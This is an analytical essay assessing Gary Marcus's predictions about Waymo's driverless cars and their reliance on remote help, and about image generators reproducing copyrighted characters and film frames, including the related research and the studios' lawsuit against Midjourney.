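Remote help can also introduce errors. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's software is supposed to reject unsafe advice. Tesla's staff may also drive a car remotely, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

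### The forecasts of autumn 2023

Marcus wrote that within a few years people would probably see the whole industry as an "epic fail", defeated by edge cases. This fits Cruise, whose robotaxis General Motors stopped funding in December 2024. The last report that the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists for Cruise covers the summer of that year. But Waymo grew from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 14 cities by September, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In September it gave 1.5 million rides in California alone. Marcus's forecast was therefore wrong about the technology, though it may still prove right about the business. In an interview quoted by strangecosmos in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's self-driving work, said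 that Waymo runs so few cars because they are not economical. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California last summer were driven without a passenger.

Marcus was right that Uber and Lyft would need human drivers "for quite some time". Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week in early 2026, while Uber handles tens of millions of trips a day, nearly all with a human driver. But he also gave the two companies bad advice when he told them to stop worrying that machines would cut them out. Waymo works through Uber in Austin and Atlanta (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), but people in San Diego and Tampa hail its cars on Waymo's own app.

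The forecast that privately owned cars would not earn money as robotaxis this decade has held so far. Tesla owners must still supervise their cars constantly. The company's own robotaxi service in Austin removed its in-car monitors only in June 2026, and *Waymo Already Won* (Wellborn, 2026) estimates that it had roughly twenty vehicles. It is too early to judge the forecast, because three years remain and a carmaker can change what its cars do with a software update.

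Marcus also said that transformers, the network design behind language models, would not get cars to Level 5. Nobody offers Level 5, so nothing has contradicted him. But the forecast has no date, and robotaxi companies don't need Level 5 to carry passengers. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, partly agrees. He told Axios that deploying the cars safely at scale takes more than better AI (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

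In an October 2023 post, Marcus called himself more optimistic than some fellow sceptics and said driverless cars would one day be safer than people, who get tired and distracted. He again gave no date, but said that getting there would take a much smarter kind of AI, one that can reason. Although nobody has built the AI he had in mind, Waymo's cars are already safer than human drivers in the areas they serve, if the company's crash figures are even roughly right.

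### Maps, lasers and stopping

Waymo's cars carry detailed maps, so they don't have to work out from scratch where the lanes and traffic lights are. Besides cameras and radar, they have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and can detect a solid object even if the software can't identify it. Waymo also limits its service to chosen areas, which reduces the number of unexpected situations. A car with this equipment can respond to a parade without understanding it, because it only has to detect that many solid objects are moving in front of it and stop, which is what Marcus said a sensible person would do.

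In 2023 Marcus passed on a rumour that Waymo needed hand-written rules for each short stretch of road, which would make every new district slow and expensive to add. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo was adding that area within a week in October 2026. That makes the rumour hard to believe, though it doesn't show how much work came beforehand. Denver, where Waymo began taking public riders in September, will test his example of snow this winter.

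Marcus said that learning from driving records would not be enough to cover edge cases, and Waymo's reliance on maps, lidar and remote staff suggests that he was right. He also said that safe driving would require something like human reasoning, but that now looks wrong in the areas where Waymo operates.

Stopping can also do harm. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first send staff a request to confirm this and wait for the answer, which usually comes promptly. At about five that afternoon the requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and cars sat at junctions. Waymo (2026) told the Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. More than 96% of the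 stops ended with the car driving on. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo's software could handle a dark traffic light. The new problem was that hundreds of cars reached dark lights at once and sent the same request to a few dozen people. Marcus had warned that remote help could add to congestion, and in this case it did. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

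In other cases the cars failed to stop. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026) also mentions problems on flooded roads. Lidar does little to solve either problem, because a car has to recognize what a bus's stop sign requires, or that the flat surface ahead is deep water. These are edge cases of the kind Marcus described, and the companies are dealing with them one at a time.

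### Disclosure before wider permits

Marcus complained in 2023 that regulators had not asked for information about remote assistance. He had also called it "insane" to expand before anyone had a well-tested answer to edge cases. Together, these criticisms imply that a company should disclose how much its cars depend on human help before a regulator lets them operate more widely.

Current practice is far from that, as Waymo's latest expansion in California shows. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which judges whether the cars drive safely, approved Waymo's larger territory on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. Waymo then needed the Commission's consent to carry passengers there. San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the blackout. In Huneycutt (2026), *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, the Commission's staff replied that they could consider only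 the company's passenger safety plan, which they approved. They had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, but whether the cars drive safely was outside their remit.

The Commission now collects data on stops, which it did not do in 2023. San Francisco's transport agencies had suggested that reports of every call for remote assistance could be useful, but the Commission required only reports of stops. Waymo still redacts parts of its reports. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout. Three weeks later, Waymo supplied its count of stops in answer to the Commission's questions, but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

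Waymo's objection that competitors would learn from the figures has some merit, but a regulator could see the details in private and publish only the number of requests per thousand miles. A better objection is that companies would try to lower that number, most easily by making cars request help less often, even when they should. Regulators would need to read the rate alongside collisions, long stops and cases of wrong advice.

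They would also need to know what happens in a crisis, because an average rate would not have predicted the evening of the blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued afterward that the government should require backup remote operations, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Before widening a permit, a regulator could ask how many requests the staff can answer at once and what the cars will do when nobody replies.

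## Copyrighted work in the output of image generators

An image generator can reproduce an existing picture when the user wanted a new one, which is the opposite of hallucination, where a model makes something up when the user wanted a fact. In January 2024, the magazine IEEE Spectrum published *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, in which Marcus and Southen documented such copying in Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, two of the leading generators at the time.

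### From "Joker" to "screencap"

Southen, who has worked on films such as *The Matrix Resurrections*, began by giving an early version of Midjourney v6 short prompts that named a film. Mind Matters' *Cyber Plagiarism* (2024) quotes one of them: "Joaquin Phoenix Joker movie, 2019, screenshot from a movie, movie scene". Midjourney produced pictures almost identical to shots from well-known films. This proved that the system could copy, but users who ask for a screenshot of a named film have little reason to object to getting one.

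The two men then tried indirect prompts, which describe a character or scene without naming it or its source. Midjourney still produced images of Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian, as well as characters from video games. This matters more because users could make a near-copy without intending to.

In a third experiment they got pictures that closely resembled particular film frames, again without naming the films. They eventually found that the single word "screencap" was enough. It is short for "screen capture", and people presumably use it online mostly for frames from films and television, so the prompt more or less asked for a film frame even though it named no film.

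DALL-E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, also drew well-known characters from indirect prompts. The prompt "animated toys" produced a collection of them. That prompt is a better example of accidental copying than "screencap", because someone designing a birthday invitation might type it and expect new toys. Other users replicated the general effect within two days of the first report.

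Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognizable characters in two weeks. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, then banned the new accounts he opened to finish the work, and did not refund his subscriptions. It also changed its terms to forbid attempts to violate intellectual property rights using the service, which could discourage others from running such tests.

Marcus and Southen use the term "existence proofs" for cases where language models reproduced training text almost word for word, because such cases show that copying happens but not how often. The same is true of their own pictures, since they don't report how many prompts Southen tried. Hundreds of characters from a thousand prompts would indicate a much higher rate of copying than hundreds from a hundred thousand. Southen was also looking for copies, unlike most users.

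### Mario and the otter

Generators of this kind learn from captioned pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. If thousands of different photographs have the caption "beach at sunset", the model does best by learning what they have in common. But if one film poster appears a thousand times under the same title, the model does best by learning the poster itself. When a model stores training examples so closely that it can reproduce them, this is called memorization.

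Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested whether Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on about 160 million images, reproduces its training images. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated images, because repeated images are far more likely to be memorized. They gave the model each image's caption 500 times and looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same picture. By a strict measure of similarity they recovered 94 training images, about one in 3,700 of those tested, and by eye they counted 109 near-copies. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) also cites both counts.

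Marcus and Southen took a related claim from a user of X, who wrote that everyone recognizes Mario and can throw the picture away, but somebody who asks for a beautiful photo of an otter leaping out of the water may get, without recognizing it, what is essentially a photograph by the little-known Mike Finklestein, who stood in the rain for three weeks to take it. A reader commenting under the article objected that a model would not remember a photograph it had seen only once.

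The reader is mostly right. A model is unlikely to reproduce an otter photograph that appears only once in its training data, because the data also contain many other photographs of otters. But Carlini and colleagues also tried to extract unusual images that appeared only once, and they recovered none from Stable Diffusion and three out of 500 from Google's Imagen. A little-known photographer's picture is also more likely to be reproduced if hundreds of websites have reposted it without credit. The risk to any one little-known photograph is small, but Marcus and Southen are right that a user would be unlikely to notice the copy.

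The pictures of Mario in the training data mostly differ from one another, so the model learns the character and can draw him in poses no artist has used. Copyright can protect a character as well as a particular picture. Carlini and colleagues counted only near-copies of whole images, so their figure leaves out most of the images Nintendo would object to.

This critique fits Marcus's general theory less well than his critiques of hallucination and driverless cars. Language models are worst at rare facts, and driverless cars have trouble in unusual situations, but image generators copy what is most common in their training data. Marcus and Southen suspected that larger models trained on more data might copy more. If so, more data wouldn't fix this problem either, but here the reason would be that the model had seen something too often.

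### Counting the characters

Unlike the Spectrum article, *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed list of 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. The open model Playground v2.5 drew about 60% of them when given the name and about 48% when given a 60-word description that left the name out. Five words that often appeared near the character's name in captions worked almost as well as the description, and "videogame, plumber" was enough to produce Mario. A second model classified whether each picture showed the character, with an accuracy of 82.5%, so the percentages are approximate.

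They also tested prompt rewriting, in which a language model makes the user's request more generic before the generator sees it. This reduced the number of characters from 30 to 14. It didn't do better because a rewritten prompt could still describe the character indirectly. One prompt for Mario described a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. When the researchers also gave the generator a list of things to avoid, including the character's name, the number fell to about four, and the pictures still matched the general request. But the researchers assumed that the system already knew which character to avoid.

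Those models are now old. In March 2026 researchers at Sony, which owns many characters, tested 14 widely used generators on 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, report that all 11 commercial systems refused some requests, at widely varying rates, but that all 14 systems still readily produced recognizable material. Two-thirds of the 1,809 prompts did not name the character, celebrity or company. Companies have added safeguards since 2024 but have not solved the problem, at least in the systems tested, which did not include Midjourney.

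Neither study shows how often ordinary users get near-copies, because the researchers designed every prompt to evoke something in particular, while an ordinary user may just want a picture of their own kitchen. Hoag and colleagues also caution that a recognizable character in an image does not amount to a legal finding of infringement. The celebrities and logos in their study mostly raise questions about publicity rights and trademarks rather than copyright.

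### Filters and comparisons

Marcus and Southen doubted that filters would work, and the later tests mostly support their doubts. Blocking the word "Batman" is easy, but He and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 let some descriptions through even though it refused names. Filters also block harmless requests, as when Bing refused to draw "a toilet in a desolate sun baked landscape". A system that returned only random noise would never infringe, as *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) points out, but nobody would want to use it.

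A company can also check the finished picture against a list of things to catch. This detects Mario however the user asked for him, but only if someone has listed him, and nobody is likely to list Finklestein's otter.

For the otter, Marcus and Southen would have liked software that names the sources of each picture. They thought this would be very hard to build, because a network keeps no record of what each training image contributed. But a developer could catch many near-copies by comparing each new picture with the training images before showing it to the user. Carlini and colleagues could not compare all of Stable Diffusion's training images with one another, which would have taken about 13 quadrillion comparisons. Checking one new picture against 160 million images takes far less work, and reverse image search already does something similar. This check would work better for the otter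 than for Mario, because a generator can draw Mario in a new pose.

Developers can also remove duplicate images before training, which deals with the cause of copied posters and film frames. This does little to stop generators from reproducing characters, because different drawings of Mario are not duplicates.

### Plagiarism and infringement

Marcus and Southen call near-copies "plagiaristic outputs" and say they leave most of the legal questions to lawyers. Plagiarism means passing off someone else's work as one's own, while infringement means copying protected work without permission or a legal excuse. A student who hands in a chapter of Dickens as his own work plagiarizes but doesn't infringe, because the copyright has expired. A company that sells Darth Vader T-shirts without a licence infringes even though no customer thinks the company created the character.

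Most of the article's examples are like the T-shirts. The otter example would fit both categories, since the user might publish Finklestein's photograph as an original picture.

In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, the law professors Mark Lemley and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette accept that generative AI may be a "plagiarism machine", though not in the sense its critics mean. They argue that it takes its ideas from other people but that its outputs rarely infringe copyright. Copyright does not protect ideas, so a person can owe someone credit for an idea without owing them money. Lemley and Ouellette can be right that infringement is rare even though He and colleagues got 60% of their characters, because those researchers set out to generate characters and most users ask for other things.

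### The studios' case against Midjourney

Marcus and Southen wrote that it was entirely possible that companies like Disney would win if they sued. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, the first time major Hollywood studios had sued an AI company, according to Georgetown Law. Warner Bros. later sued Midjourney too, and the court joined the two cases in November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers suit v Midjourney* (2025). Nobody yet knows who will win.

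The studios object both to the copies Midjourney made for training and to the pictures it produces. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the studios argue that even if the court decides that subscribers make the infringing pictures, Midjourney is still liable because it can exclude works from its training data and control what subscribers request.

Midjourney relies on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Midjourney says that it learns patterns and techniques from pictures, as any artist does, and creates new works from scratch. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Midjourney also says it cannot police tens of millions of users and depends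 on copyright owners to notify it. The comparison with artists is reasonable for style and technique but weaker for Darth Vader, because an artist who learned by copying film stills would still need permission to sell the copies.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to throw out the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement. It cited *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October. If Midjourney wins the motion, the studios can still argue that the company itself does the copying. Who is liable also matters to users, who can infringe without meaning to. Someone who types "animated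 toys" is much less likely to spot a near-copy than the company that chose the training data.

In June 2026 a magistrate judge in the case ruled that the studios need not reveal the prompts they tried but left out of their complaint. Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, objects that this makes it harder to find out how much effort the copying took. The judge thought the unused prompts mattered little compared with the tens of millions of subscribers' prompts associated with the studios' works. The two sides were arranging to sample those prompts. A good sample would show what real users asked for and how often they got a near-copy, which Marcus and Southen could not measure.

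On 29 September 2026 the court also approved an agreement on training data. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used for versions 4 to 8 and for its video model into storage that the studios' lawyers control, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The agreement covers version 6, which Southen tested, so the studios' experts could check whether the frames he obtained were in the data and how many times each appeared.

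### Is training itself fair?

Williams (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that American courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. Two federal judges in California ruled on language models and books in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found the training to be fair use but ruled against Anthropic over its library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to their market, and warned that other authors with better evidence might win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. Neither developer lost over near-copies in its model's output, but such near-copies are the main evidence against Midjourney.

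The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite conclusion on 29 September 2026 in a case about a legal search tool. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to train a competing product. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair. Ross lost even though its tool showed users only passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. By that reasoning, a company could be liable for how it trained its model even if it filtered every near-copy from the model's output.

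The ruling does not bind the court in California, and the facts differ. Ross's tool was not generative, and Ross wanted to replace Westlaw, whereas Midjourney doesn't release films, although it might well take work from illustrators or reduce what studios can charge for licences. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a copyright owners' group, Madigan (2026) sees the ruling as a warning for companies like Midjourney. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

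### Consent, payment and disclosure

Marcus and Southen conclude that, until somebody can trace sources accurately or filter out the vast majority of violations, the only ethical course is to train on properly licensed work. Elsewhere in the article they write that no creator's work should ever be used for commercial training without consent. A good enough filter would make unlicensed training acceptable under the first position but not the second, because the company would still have used the work. They seem to really believe the second, but near-copies do little to support it. These help to show that a company trained on a film, but not whether it owed the studio anything for doing so.

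Licensing the training images would not stop near-copies either. A model can memorize a licensed photograph as easily as any other, so the licence would have to cover the model's output as well as its training. Licensed collections can also contain characters the seller doesn't own, such as Mario in a snapshot of a child wearing a Mario costume.

Finding the owners is also a practical problem. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, said that the company had not sought consent because there was no real way to collect a hundred million images "and know where they're coming from". Open Future's *Copyright has a discovery problem* (2024) discusses the same difficulty. This difficulty is a good reason to build a registry but a weak excuse for using the pictures, since a company can leave out any picture whose owner it cannot find. Doing so would make the collection smaller and perhaps the model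 worse, as Marcus and Southen admit.

They compare licensing with music streaming, which pays for recordings that Napster's users once shared for free. Streaming services can count how often people play each song, but nobody can yet measure how much each photograph contributes to a generated picture, so a company would probably pay a flat rate. If it spent $100 million a year on 160 million images, it would pay about 63 cents for each, and a photographer with a thousand pictures in the collection would get $625. Disney could negotiate a much higher rate. Licensing would also give Finklestein the right to refuse, which may matter more to him than the money.

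A photographer has to know that a company used his work before he can refuse or sue. Large copyright owners sometimes find out. In July 2026 the car-photography company Evox sued Stability AI and others over at least 100,000 photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. The order in the Midjourney case lets only the studios' lawyers and experts see the training data. The kind of disclosure Marcus wants would help photographers more if each company let people search its training data for their own pictures, which it could do without publishing the whole collection.
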